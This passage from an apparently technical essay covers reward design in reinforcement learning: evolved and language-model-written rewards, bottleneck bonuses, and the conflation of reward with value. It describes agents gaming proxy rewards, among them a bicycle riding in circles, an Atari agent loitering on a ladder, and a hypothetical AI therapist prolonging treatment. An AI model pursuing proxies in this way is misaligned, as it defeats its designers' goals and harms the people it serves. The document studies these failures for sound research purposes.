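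The center bonus saves steps in every placement, and the agent can collect it later without a detour because every trip crosses the center. A program with this bonus will tend to have more descendants, as long as the bonus is too small to make the agent stay at the center instead of going on to eat.

Like the thirst penalty, the center bonus lets the agent learn before its first meal what it would otherwise learn only afterwards. Evolution can provide this head start because the center is in the same place in every lifetime.

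The north bonus can be written as a shorter program than the center bonus. If x and y are both 0 at the center, "y, 0.01, multiply" gives a higher reward further north. A reward that is highest at the center needs a longer program, such as "x, x, multiply, y, y, multiply, add, −0.01, multiply". A random first generation is therefore more likely to contain the north bonus, but scoring across many placements removes it. If the search tested each program in only one random placement, food would be in the north arm a quarter of the time, and the north bonus would then look just as good as the center bonus.

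### A passage that only some routes need

A feature does not have to be on every route for selection to keep it. Suppose a bonus gains g units of fitness in each placement where it helps and loses ℓ units in each placement where it hurts. If it helps in n placements and hurts in m, it raises average fitness when

n · g > m · ℓ

On an H-shaped map with food and water at two of the four tips, the agent needs the crossbar only when food and water are on different uprights, which happens in 8 of the 12 placements. In the other 4, a bonus for the crossbar may draw the agent away from the upright that has both. The bonus raises average fitness as long as the loss in each of these 4 placements is less than twice the gain in each of the other 8. An evolved reward might therefore include the bonus even though it harms agents in a third of the placements.

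The squares where the crossbar meets the uprights are better candidates. The left junction is useful in 10 of the 12 placements, because the route crosses it unless food and water are both on the right. The right junction is also useful in 10. A search that can reward several places might reward both junctions.

The map from the experiments is closer to the H than to the star, since its most useful gap is on the route in 8 placements. An evolved program with access to x and y could have rewarded that gap, which would fit the small improvement Niekum reports. Other uses of position would fit too, such as a penalty for squares on few routes.

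All these examples depend on the walls staying in the same place. If the star's center moved from one environment to the next, a bonus for fixed coordinates would help the agent in some lifetimes and mislead it in others, just as a corner bonus does. A reward function could then encode the passage only if it had another input that identified the passage, such as the number of open directions around the agent.

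Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, describe a related way to carry knowledge over to new situations. Their agent works through a series of related tasks and learns to predict intermediate rewards, which speed up its learning in later tasks. They tested this on a rod-positioning task. The agent builds the predictor from its own experience, so it doesn't need an outer search over many lifetimes.

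### Looking for bottlenecks directly

Niekum suggested that an evolved reward might eventually help an agent identify useful skills and so break a large problem into smaller ones. Other researchers working with Barto had already developed methods that do this by looking for bottlenecks directly.

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning using Diverse Density*, look for states that appear in many of an agent's successful attempts at a task but not in its unsuccessful ones. In a grid with two rooms and the goal in the second, the method identifies the doorway, because the agent cannot succeed without passing through it. The agent then learns a separate skill for getting to the doorway, which it can use like a single action. However, the agent has to succeed several times before the method can identify these states.

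Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by ignoring success. They define the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it, and compare the novelty of the states just after a point on the agent's path with that of the states just before it. Suppose the agent has visited each square in its first room about 100 times and each square just beyond the doorway about 4 times. Novelty rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the agent goes through, a ratio of 5. In the middle of a room, the ratio is usually close to 1. States that often have a high ratio become subgoals.

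In a later paper, *Skill Characterization Based on Betweenness* (2008), Şimşek and Barto use a measure from the study of networks. The betweenness of a state v is

B(v) = Σ w(s, t) · σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t)

The sum runs over all pairs of a starting state s and a destination t. Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w(s, t) is the pair's weight. States with a higher betweenness than their neighbors become subgoals. If the weight is 1 for trips between the possible food and water places and 0 for all others, the center of the star scores 12, the crossbar of the H scores 8 and each of its junctions scores 10. These match the earlier counts but are calculated directly from the map, without simulating any agents' lifetimes.

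A designer who only wants to find a passage would therefore do better with one of these methods than with evolution. These methods can also find the passage in a new map, whereas an evolved reward keeps favoring whatever was useful in the environments where the search ran. But a location's high betweenness does not show that a bonus for reaching it would help the agent. A fast learner may gain nothing from a bonus for reaching the center, and a slow one may gain more from a bonus for drinking. An evolutionary search tests each reward on the actual agent, so it can find the bonus that helps most, even if that bonus is unrelated to routes.

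McGovern and Barto also use the doorway differently, making it the goal of a separate skill while the agent's overall reward still comes from the task. An evolved bonus for a doorway becomes part of the reward itself, so the agent receives it for the rest of its life, even if going there stops being useful.

### Following a gradient

Evolution uses only each candidate's fitness, with no information about which part of the program was responsible for it. Chandak's reinforcement learning lecture notes, *CMPSCI 687* (2019), describe this kind of black-box search and mention the gradient method of Sorg and colleagues as an alternative.

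Dabney and Barto also use a gradient, which they calculate from the record of a whole lifetime. A change in the reward for one step changes the agent's Q-values, which affect how likely it is to choose each action and therefore how much fitness it collects. The action probabilities vary smoothly with the Q-values, so each of these effects has a derivative. The method multiplies these derivatives, working backwards from the last step of the lifetime to the first. It then adjusts the reward function and runs a new lifetime.

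In the Hungry-Thirsty world, this took more than 100 lifetimes but only minutes of computing, and Dabney and Barto describe it as much faster than exhaustive or genetic search. The resulting reward was almost as good as the best one from 2009. But a gradient method has no direction to follow if an agent never eats, because its fitness stays at zero after any small change to the reward. Agents with random rewards often never ate. When this happened, Dabney and Barto lowered the rewards by random amounts, mostly for the steps the agent had taken most often, and tried again. The method can also get stuck at a reward function that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better.

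In the Boxes world, the method found a reward that worked very well in some placements, but in others the agents failed to learn. Total fitness across the test environments was still slightly higher (13,833) than with the best reward from the exhaustive search (13,374), and Dabney and Barto point out that total fitness was what they had asked the method to maximize. A reward function with the highest average fitness may therefore work well in only some of the environments instead of capturing a feature they all share, and the average alone does not show which is the case.

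As a shortcut, they also tried using the optimal value function as the reward in a three-room grid with a fixed goal, since states on the way to the goal have a high value. Agents trained this way did no better than agents with random negative rewards and spent most of their time at one square that was not the goal, probably because they could keep collecting reward there. A reward based on the change in value from one step to the next worked well, but obtaining those values required solving the task first. The reward from the gradient method did equally well without needing a solution in advance.

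Dabney and Barto also included a reward they wrote by hand in these comparisons. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, it gave 1.0 for a meal and −0.1 for every other step, and it did slightly better than the gradient method's reward. In the Boxes world, a similar hand-written reward reached a total of 11,847, about 14% less than the gradient method's. They acknowledge that they had not yet tried their method on a problem where a hand-written reward would do badly.

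## Would a human designer have missed what the search found?

On the star-shaped map, every route between food and water crosses the center, so selection would tend to keep a small bonus for being there. A human designer might miss that bonus because they didn't notice that all the routes cross the center. They might also make the bonus so large that the agent stays there instead of eating, or decide not to reward being at the center because the agent is supposed to eat.

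A designer missed what the search found only if they did not notice the center. A designer who misjudged the size of the bonus might have corrected it after a few more attempts, and one who refused to use it already knew about the center.

### Thirty experts in the Hungry-Thirsty world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train the best agent they could in a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world. They came from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. In one hour, each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4 by 4 grid.

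Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it collected as many meals as the best policy under a meals-only reward. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighboring corners, but for only 14 when they were as far apart as possible. Under the other 16, even an agent that learned perfectly would eat fewer meals than the best meals-only policy.

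The table compares two of the failed rewards with the best reward from the 2009 search and the best from Booth and colleagues' new search of 5,196 candidates.

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the 2009 search | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Participant 25 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Participant 23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
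| Best in the new search (γ = 0.99) | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Participant 25 ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave them numbers in that order. Each number looks sensible by itself, but the agent adds them up over time. At the food, it gains 1.0 per step for about ten steps, until thirst returns and it can no longer eat. It then loses 1.0 per step until it reaches the water, which can be nine steps away, so the loss nearly cancels the gain. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it usually gains 0.3 per step, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat.

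Most of the experts (83%) ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. The experts clearly misjudged weights, but the study can't show whether people overlook features, because participants could use only hunger and thirst as inputs and could not reward a location.

In the last row of the table, a designer who ignored thirst would have missed nothing. The 2009 search added a thirst penalty of 0.04, but the best reward in the new search treats a hungry agent the same whether or not it is thirsty. The new agents trained for 400,000 steps instead of 75,000, so they may have had enough time to learn what water is for. Booth and colleagues also tested 107 of the participants' rewards with algorithms that use neural networks. For two of these algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best reward was the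 objective itself, which gives 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Participants tried about four different rewards each, and many discarded a good one. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 cases, a discarded reward did far better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. With the DDQN algorithm, one participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 meals over 5,000 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted reward.

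Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that a reward works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tried it with but poorly with others. To see how common it is, they ranked the 5,196 candidates by number of meals under different settings and compared the rankings, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking that scored only 0.07 against the original, and changing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.25 produced one that scored 0.11. One handwritten reward led to 232,055 meals with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

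This affects every comparison between human and searched rewards. If researchers use the same algorithm to test candidates during the search and to compare the winner with a human reward, the winner has an advantage, and we can infer little from it about what the person overlooked.

Most practitioners, too, design rewards by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 89% of those surveyed said their rewards were suboptimal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes the same practice in research on self-driving cars. In all eight publications whose authors explained their process, the researchers had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably.

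### The same terms with better weights

An early system, AutoRL, automated only the last part of that process. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019), AutoRL adjusted the weights in the standard rewards for four simulated movement tasks. For a running humanoid, people had combined terms for speed, time without falling, effort and impact. AutoRL trained up to 1,000 agents per task with different weights. The search's only feedback was a score for each trained agent, such as the distance it had traveled.

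The searched weights beat the hand-tuned ones on all four tasks. The largest reported gain, 489% on the humanoid, is relative to a baseline in which a search tuned the learning settings, such as the learning rate, instead of the reward, so it doesn't measure improvement over the hand-tuned reward. When Faust and colleagues used the standard reward as the search's score, agents trained on a reweighted version collected more of the standard reward than agents trained on it directly. AutoRL could not add terms to the reward, so all its gains came from finding better weights than people had set.

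Ma and colleagues gave their search, Eureka, much more freedom by having the language model GPT-4 write each reward as a short program. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the program can measure, such as fingertip positions. After each round of 16 programs, it also receives the best program, its score and a record of how each term of its reward changed during training, and then writes 16 more. Five runs of five rounds each produce up to 400 programs per task. Without the term-by-term record, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

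The Eureka paper compares the system's rewards with those written by the researchers who built 29 simulated robot tasks. Its headline reports that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The detailed counts, 9 of 9 tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, also come to 83%, but they include tasks on which Eureka only matched the human reward.

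One of the tasks shows where such a gain can come from. Two robot hands have to pick up a kettle and a bucket and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The human reward subtracted the distance from each hand's fingertips to its handle, and added a bonus for bringing the spout close to the bucket once both hands were near. Agents trained on it succeeded 11% of the time. After one round of revision, the success rate was 91%, although the new program used the same measurements. It multiplied the spout bonus by five and compressed the two distance penalties, so that fingertip distances of 0.4 and 0.8 give a total penalty of about 0.27 instead of 1.2. The person who wrote the original reward had noticed everything that mattered but had given the final step too little weight.

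Ma and colleagues repeated this test on several tasks, and Eureka improved the human reward it started from in every one. They suggest that designers generally know which variables are relevant but are less good at building rewards from them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* supports this with a comparison of six automatic methods, in which most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients.

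### What a low correlation means

Ma and colleagues also measured how similar Eureka's rewards were to human ones by calculating both at each step of an agent's training and correlating them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, but the agent trained with Eureka's reward did much better than the one trained with the human reward. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover principles of reward design that run counter to human intuition.

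The published programs suggest a more modest reading. In one task where Eureka's reward correlated negatively with the human reward (−0.30), a robot arm opens a drawer. Eureka's reward improved on the plain success measure almost 12 times as much as the human reward did. It has three terms: the distance from the gripper to the handle, the distance from the two fingers to the handle, and how far the drawer is open. A person could easily think of all three, but the third is unusual because it grows exponentially. It is about 7 when the drawer is open by 0.1 and about 400 at 0.3, while neither of the others can exceed 1. A few steps with very large rewards can dominate a correlation, so two rewards may correlate poorly even if they encourage the same behavior.

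### Features that did not come to mind

AutoRL could not find a feature that people had left out. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) removed that restriction for the video game Pong. A network with inherited weights produced the reward signal at each time step, and evolution altered that signal. The agents played against an opponent and developed complex behaviors. This shows that evolution can work without a human-supplied list of features, but it doesn't show that a person would have written a worse reward.

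*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that designers leave things out. It also uses GPT-4 to write reward programs, but it keeps a population of them. GPT-4 either changes one term of a program or combines terms from two, using the task description and the names of some measurements. In the main version, human feedback replaces a numerical score for success. People watch pairs of videos, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or needs improvement. In each generation, ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each.

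The baseline for the driving task was unusually strong because Hazra and colleagues started with a reward based on established practice and chose the best weights by testing every combination on a grid. For the other two tasks, running upright and opening a door with a robot hand, they used the rewards supplied with the simulators. New evaluators then compared videos of the best agents. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, a chess system in which each competitor starts at 1,500 and gains points by winning comparisons. "Automatic" means a hand-designed score replaced the human judgments during the search.

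| Source of the reward | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

A human driver scored 1,586 on the driving task, only slightly more than REvolve. By the usual Elo formula, REvolve's 178-point lead over the expert reward means it would win about 74% of direct comparisons. Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice because a single generation took one to two days on 16 processors, so small differences in the table mean little. But the expert reward came last in all three tasks.

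The grid search had already tuned the driving reward's weights, so poor weights are a less likely explanation here than in the kettle task. The expert's terms may have had the wrong form, or useful terms may have been missing, but the comparison does not distinguish between these possibilities. Hazra and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A designer may forget a feature while writing code but notice that it is missing when watching a video.

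*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) goes further and withholds the goal from the search. A vision-language model writes ten reward programs using only the measurements and actions available to the agent. It gets no task description or success score. After the agents have trained for a while, the model ranks them in a tournament by comparing their videos in pairs, then revises or drops the weaker programs. Important objects in the test worlds stay hidden until the agent finds them. One world is a cross-shaped corridor in which a locked door, a fire and an enemy block the goal, and the key, bucket and sword are in the other arms.

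WATERFALL did better in these worlds than agents given only a reward for success, standard curiosity bonuses, or rewards from other language-model systems, including Eureka. In a test of its judgments, the model picked the more successful agent in 169 of 180 pairs. But Triantafyllidis and colleagues did not compare WATERFALL with a detailed handwritten reward. Their results show that a search can find useful intermediate steps without being given the goal, but not that people would have overlooked those steps.

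### Rewards that a designer would refuse

A designer might leave out a bonus for the center of the star on principle. Booth and colleagues quote the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, which advises that a reward should convey what the agent should achieve, not how. A designer who followed this rule would reject the bonus even after noticing that every route crosses the center.

Experts rarely follow the rule. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties beyond the objective, although every available algorithm could learn without them. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves add an exploration bonus to one of their agents. Experts therefore seem willing to reward things other than the goal, at least when these obviously lead towards it.

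A human designer might reject a reward that contradicts the goal. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for some lifetimes penalized fish, even though the designer valued fish more than bait. Few people would try that reward, and those who did might mistake its success for an error.

A person may also reject a reward program because it looks broken. Eureka wrote one for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. Its correlation with the human reward was −0.26, but it improved on the plain success measure 1.45 times as much as the human reward did. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all four signs describes the same orientation. Yet the program's rotation term gives 1.65 if the object matches the target with the signs reversed and only 1 if it matches with the same signs, which is also what it gives if the object is half a turn away.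 A careful programmer would probably have corrected this before training. The agent succeeded anyway, perhaps because of the other terms, so the odd formula is weak evidence of an insight that people lack.

### What people can see without a search

A person looking at a drawing of the star map will probably see at once that every route crosses the center, while an evolutionary search can detect the center's usefulness only from the scores of many agents. This gives the person an advantage in noticing the feature on a small map, though they could still misjudge the bonus. People can also choose the numbers well, as Dabney and Barto did in their handwritten reward for the Hungry-Thirsty world.

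This advantage shrinks as the environment becomes harder to picture. The simulated humanoid used by Hazra and colleagues produces 376 measurements at every step, and nobody can find a bottleneck in those by looking. If searches do find features that people overlook, they are more likely to do so in such environments than on a grid of 36 squares.

Searches that use language models are a poor test of what people would miss, because the models have learned from human text and code. Hazra and colleagues changed the variable names and did not mention the simulator, so that GPT-4 would be less likely to copy a published reward, but this does not remove the model's general knowledge about driving or running. Some systems deliberately restrict the search to familiar ideas. *R²E* (2026) instructs the language model to make every term correspond to a clear behavior, such as approaching the goal or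 avoiding collisions. A search under this rule is unlikely to return a feature that a person could not have named.

The models' advantage seems to come mostly from making more attempts. Eureka's programs generally did worse than the human rewards at first and overtook them only after several rounds of testing and revision. When Triantafyllidis and colleagues did not let WATERFALL revise its programs, the agents never succeeded. Booth's participants tried about four rewards in an hour, while Eureka could try 400 for each task. A fairer test would let people reward locations on a map with a bottleneck and train as many agents as the search does.

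## When does a useful step become something the agent pursues for its own sake?

A small bonus for being at the center of the star map helps an agent learn the way between food and water sooner. Once the agent knows the way, it no longer needs the bonus but still receives it. If it keeps learning, it may find that staying at the center earns more reward than eating. This can happen even on the same map if the agent lives longer, or learns better, than the agents in the search did.

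### How large the bonus can be

Take an agent that knows the whole map, with food at the end of one three-step arm and water at the end of another. To keep the sums simple, suppose it becomes thirsty right after each meal and at no other time. A round trip then takes 14 steps: 12 moves, one drink and one meal. The agent earns 1 for the meal and crosses the center twice, so with a center bonus of c its average reward per step is

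(1 + 2c) / 14

An agent that stands at the center earns c per step. Standing there is better than eating when c > (1 + 2c)/14, which simplifies to c > 1/12, or about 0.083. A perfect learner keeps eating if c is below that value, but goes to the center and never eats again if c is above it.

If every action moves the agent, it has to step out of the center and back in, so it collects the bonus only every second step. That earns c/2 per step, which beats the round trip only when c > 1/5. A bonus of 0.1 is therefore safe for this agent, but it would stop eating if the designer gave it an action for waiting.

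The limits also depend on the length of the trip. With arms of n steps, a round trip takes 4n + 2 steps, and the same calculation gives limits of 1/(4n) for an agent that can wait and 1/(2n − 1) for one that can't.

| Arm length | Steps per meal | Largest safe bonus if the agent can wait | Largest safe bonus if it must keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 0.083 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 42 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
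| 25 | 102 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

These figures weight every step of the agent's life equally. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, which favors waiting because the bonus arrives immediately while the next meal may be 11 steps away. For an agent that can wait, the limit on the three-step star falls slightly, to 0.080, at γ = 0.99 and to about 0.05 at γ = 0.9. Lowering γ alone could therefore make a safe bonus harmful.

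### Why a short test can miss the problem

A search removes a harmful bonus only if the agents it tests stop eating. Some will stop almost at once. For example, a new agent with an empty Q-table may wait at the center by chance, receive the bonus, and keep waiting. It then eats almost nothing, so the search discards the reward function. The harm is harder to detect if the agent learns the round trip first.

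Suppose an agent must keep moving, and a designer trains it with a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.99 until its Q-table is accurate. The designer then adds a waiting action, whose Q-values start at zero. The learning rate is 0.1, and the agent picks one of its five actions at random on one step in ten.

When the agent crosses the center on its way to the water, its entry for continuing is about 8.28. Waiting one step and then continuing would be worth slightly more, about 8.29, but the agent's entry for waiting is still below 8.28. Each time the agent happens to wait, that entry moves a tenth of the way from its current value towards 8.29, and it takes 59 waits to pass 8.28. The agent waits by chance on about one crossing in 50 and crosses in this direction once every 14 steps, so it goes on eating for roughly 59 × 50 × 14 steps, or about 40,000. After that it prefers to wait, and each further bonus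 strengthens the preference.

A test with lifetimes of 20,000 steps would record about 1,400 meals and no sign of trouble. An agent with the same reward function but a learning rate of 0.5 needs only nine tries and stops eating after about 6,000 steps, so it eats about 450 meals in the same lifetime. This faster learner collects more reward but does much worse by the designer's objective.

According to Sorg and colleagues, a reward that differs from the designer's objective can help an agent by compensating for its limits. Removing those limits removes the benefit, but the reward stays in place and can still do harm.

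### Conflating reward and value

The center has a high value because it leads to food, but the bonus makes it rewarding in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflation. They show that in some environments even slight conflation leads to the worst possible result, although it rewards the agent for reaching states from which a person would expect good things to follow.

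Their agent lives forever and tries to maximize its average reward per step. Let r be the true reward, which expresses the designer's objective. The value V\*(s) is the expected sum, from state s onwards, of each reward minus the long-run average, for an agent that follows the best policy. Subtracting the average is necessary because the total reward in an endless life can be infinite. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers m > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

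m r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

The numbers m and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they do not change which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β. When β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward, and when β = 1, it rewards value alone.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a "common state" with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the "instrumental goal", which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M. After the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

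Suppose ε = 1/98 and M = 101. A round trip then takes 100 steps on average, almost all of them in the common state, and earns 101 − 1 = 100. The best policy therefore averages a reward of 1 per step. The table uses β = 0.03, which makes the proxy 97% reward and 3% value. Only differences in value matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward at β = 0.03 |
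|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 98 | 1.97 |
| Terminal goal | 101 | 100 | 100.97 |

The proxy still gives by far the largest reward at the terminal goal. But the agent can be there only 1% of the time, so round trips earn an average of (1.97 + 100.97)/100, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.97. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 is enough to cause this.

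The theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation β\*, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns a true average of −1 if ε is small enough and M is large enough. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*² are sufficient. For a conflation of 10%, that means ε below 1/30 and M above 900. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since the example above fails at 3% with an M of only 101.

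The definition also applies to the star map, although a bonus at the center alone does not fit it exactly, because value rises with every step towards the next meal. An agent whose reward includes some of this value would do best to wait on the food square, just before eating. If a meal takes L steps, the agent stops eating once β exceeds 2/(L − 1). The agent can therefore tolerate less conflation when the real reward is rarer: the limit is 2/13, or about 15%, for the 14-step trip, but about 2% for a trip of 100 steps, as in the three-state example.

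### Where conflation does serious harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make it sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer a high reward but cannot be visited frequently.
- Some states have a high value and can be visited frequently, but their reward is well below average.

The star map has both properties in a mild form. The agent can eat at most once every 14 steps. It can wait at the center for any length of time, and the only penalty is the meals it misses.

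In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key to finish a level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 on a reward learned from human feedback, that climbs to the top rung and stays there. Finishing the level would end the game and all further reward, but the agent can reach the top rung repeatedly. A video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder, which suggests conflation, meaning that the learned reward treats a useful step as a goal in itself. In another game, Private Eye, an agent moves back and forth below a window where a suspect is hiding. Marklund and colleagues do not count this as conflation, because the learned reward seems to be for almost catching the suspect.

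They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with the patient resisting a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for perhaps a minute, and then for longer and longer. A reward function learned by comparing transcripts of good therapists would probably reward these short exercises. Because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the program would do best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. In a third example, the designer's final goal is for an agent to switch itself off. If the reward also covers the steps that lead to shutdown, the agent has a reason to keep taking those steps without ever finishing.

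In the first two of these cases the reward comes from human judgments, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a common way of learning from such judgments produces conflation. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate the cause with a robot that has to reach a treasure in one corner of a grid. A person comparing two short paths that don't reach the treasure will prefer the one that goes towards it. The standard method assumes that people judge a path only by the rewards along it, so it treats the squares nearer the treasure as rewarding in themselves.

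If people choose between single steps in this way, and the data link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so conflation is 100%. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst outcome for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/98, an M of 1.02 is enough.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem about slight conflation covers only their three-state example, and they leave a general version for later work. They expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They have not yet investigated how often the failure occurs in real environments.

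They mention evolved rewards only briefly, as a case where reward functions often include instrumental goals because these speed up learning. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes the proxy perfectly, and it does not cover how the proxy is chosen. An evolutionary search scores each candidate by the designer's objective, so if the agents it tests settle at the instrumental goal, their score of −1 per step eliminates the candidate. This protection depends on the agents tested. A reward function survives if they reach the terminal goal often enough during the test, even if a better learner would settle at the instrumental goal.

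### Rewarding the change instead of the state

A designer can encourage an agent to go to the center without giving it a reason to stay. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to do this with potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

Suppose the potential, a score Φ given to each square, is 1 at the center and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The shaping reward is then 0.99 for entering the center, −1 for leaving it, and −0.01 for each step of waiting there. Once in the center, an agent that waits forever gets a discounted total of −1, the same as an agent that leaves at once and never returns. The shaping reward therefore doesn't affect the choice between them, which depends only on the meals. This is true even though the potential is as large as the reward for a meal,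 whereas an ordinary bonus of more than a twelfth of that size would stop a perfect learner from eating.

This works for any potential and any environment because the terms cancel. Over a lifetime that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the agent runs forever, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent starts, so the best policy doesn't change.

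Without this cancellation, an agent can gain net reward by going around a loop. In the 1990s, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination and rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned points on the half of each circle that went towards the destination and lost none on the other half, as the writer Brian Christian explains in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021, *#92*).

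Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a designer can be sure of preserving the best policy only if the change is potential-based, multiplies all rewards by a positive number, or adds a constant to them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. A plain bonus for being at the center is not potential-based. It may be harmless on a particular map, as a bonus of 0.05 is on the three-step star, but someone has to check the map to know.

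The choice of potential still affects how fast the agent learns. A natural choice is the optimal value function. The agent's reward for an action is then, on average, that action's value minus the best action's value, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. This fits what Dabney and Barto found in their three-room grid, where the optimal value function made a bad reward but its change from step to step made a good one. Marklund and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, agents did poorly on a set of tasks when they maximized a learned reward that only approximated the difference between an action's value and the best action's. A likely reason is that small errors don't cancel around a loop, so the agent can again gain by repeating it.

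### Why Niekum wanted more than shaping

Potential-based shaping seems to remove the danger, and an evolutionary search could stay within it by evolving the potential function Φ instead of the reward. Niekum cites a 2008 study by Uchibe and Doya that explored only shaping rewards. He instead wanted reward functions that define a new problem, easier than the original but with a closely related solution. He writes that shaping rewards "do not redefine the problem" and can be "learned away" by the agent.

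The second point relies on Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the Q-table with different values (*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, 2003).

On the star map, better starting values may be enough, because the agent has to learn the way to the center only once. Niekum's objection is stronger when the agent's limits are permanent. The worm-hunting planner, for example, needed a reward that changed its best policy.

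But the property that lets a reward help such an agent also lets it do harm. Niekum says the new problem should have a solution closely related to the original one. On the star map, a center bonus of 0.05 meets this condition because a perfect learner would still make the same round trips, but a bonus of 0.1 does not if the agent can wait. The search doesn't check the condition directly, because it doesn't compute the best policy under each candidate reward. It only measures what its agents achieve in the time they have, and the two bonuses may score equally well on that measure.

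Another way to avoid this problem is to make the reward depend on what the agent has already done. The reward that Zheng and colleagues found by search encouraged agents to explore until they had found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration. Similarly, a center bonus that ended after the first hundred crossings would give the agent the same early help as a permanent one, but a perfect learner could not keep collecting it indefinitely.

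### Agents that starved near trees

In an early experiment with evolved rewards, agents seem to have kept pursuing a useful step until it killed them. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulated population of agents on a grid with food, predators and trees.

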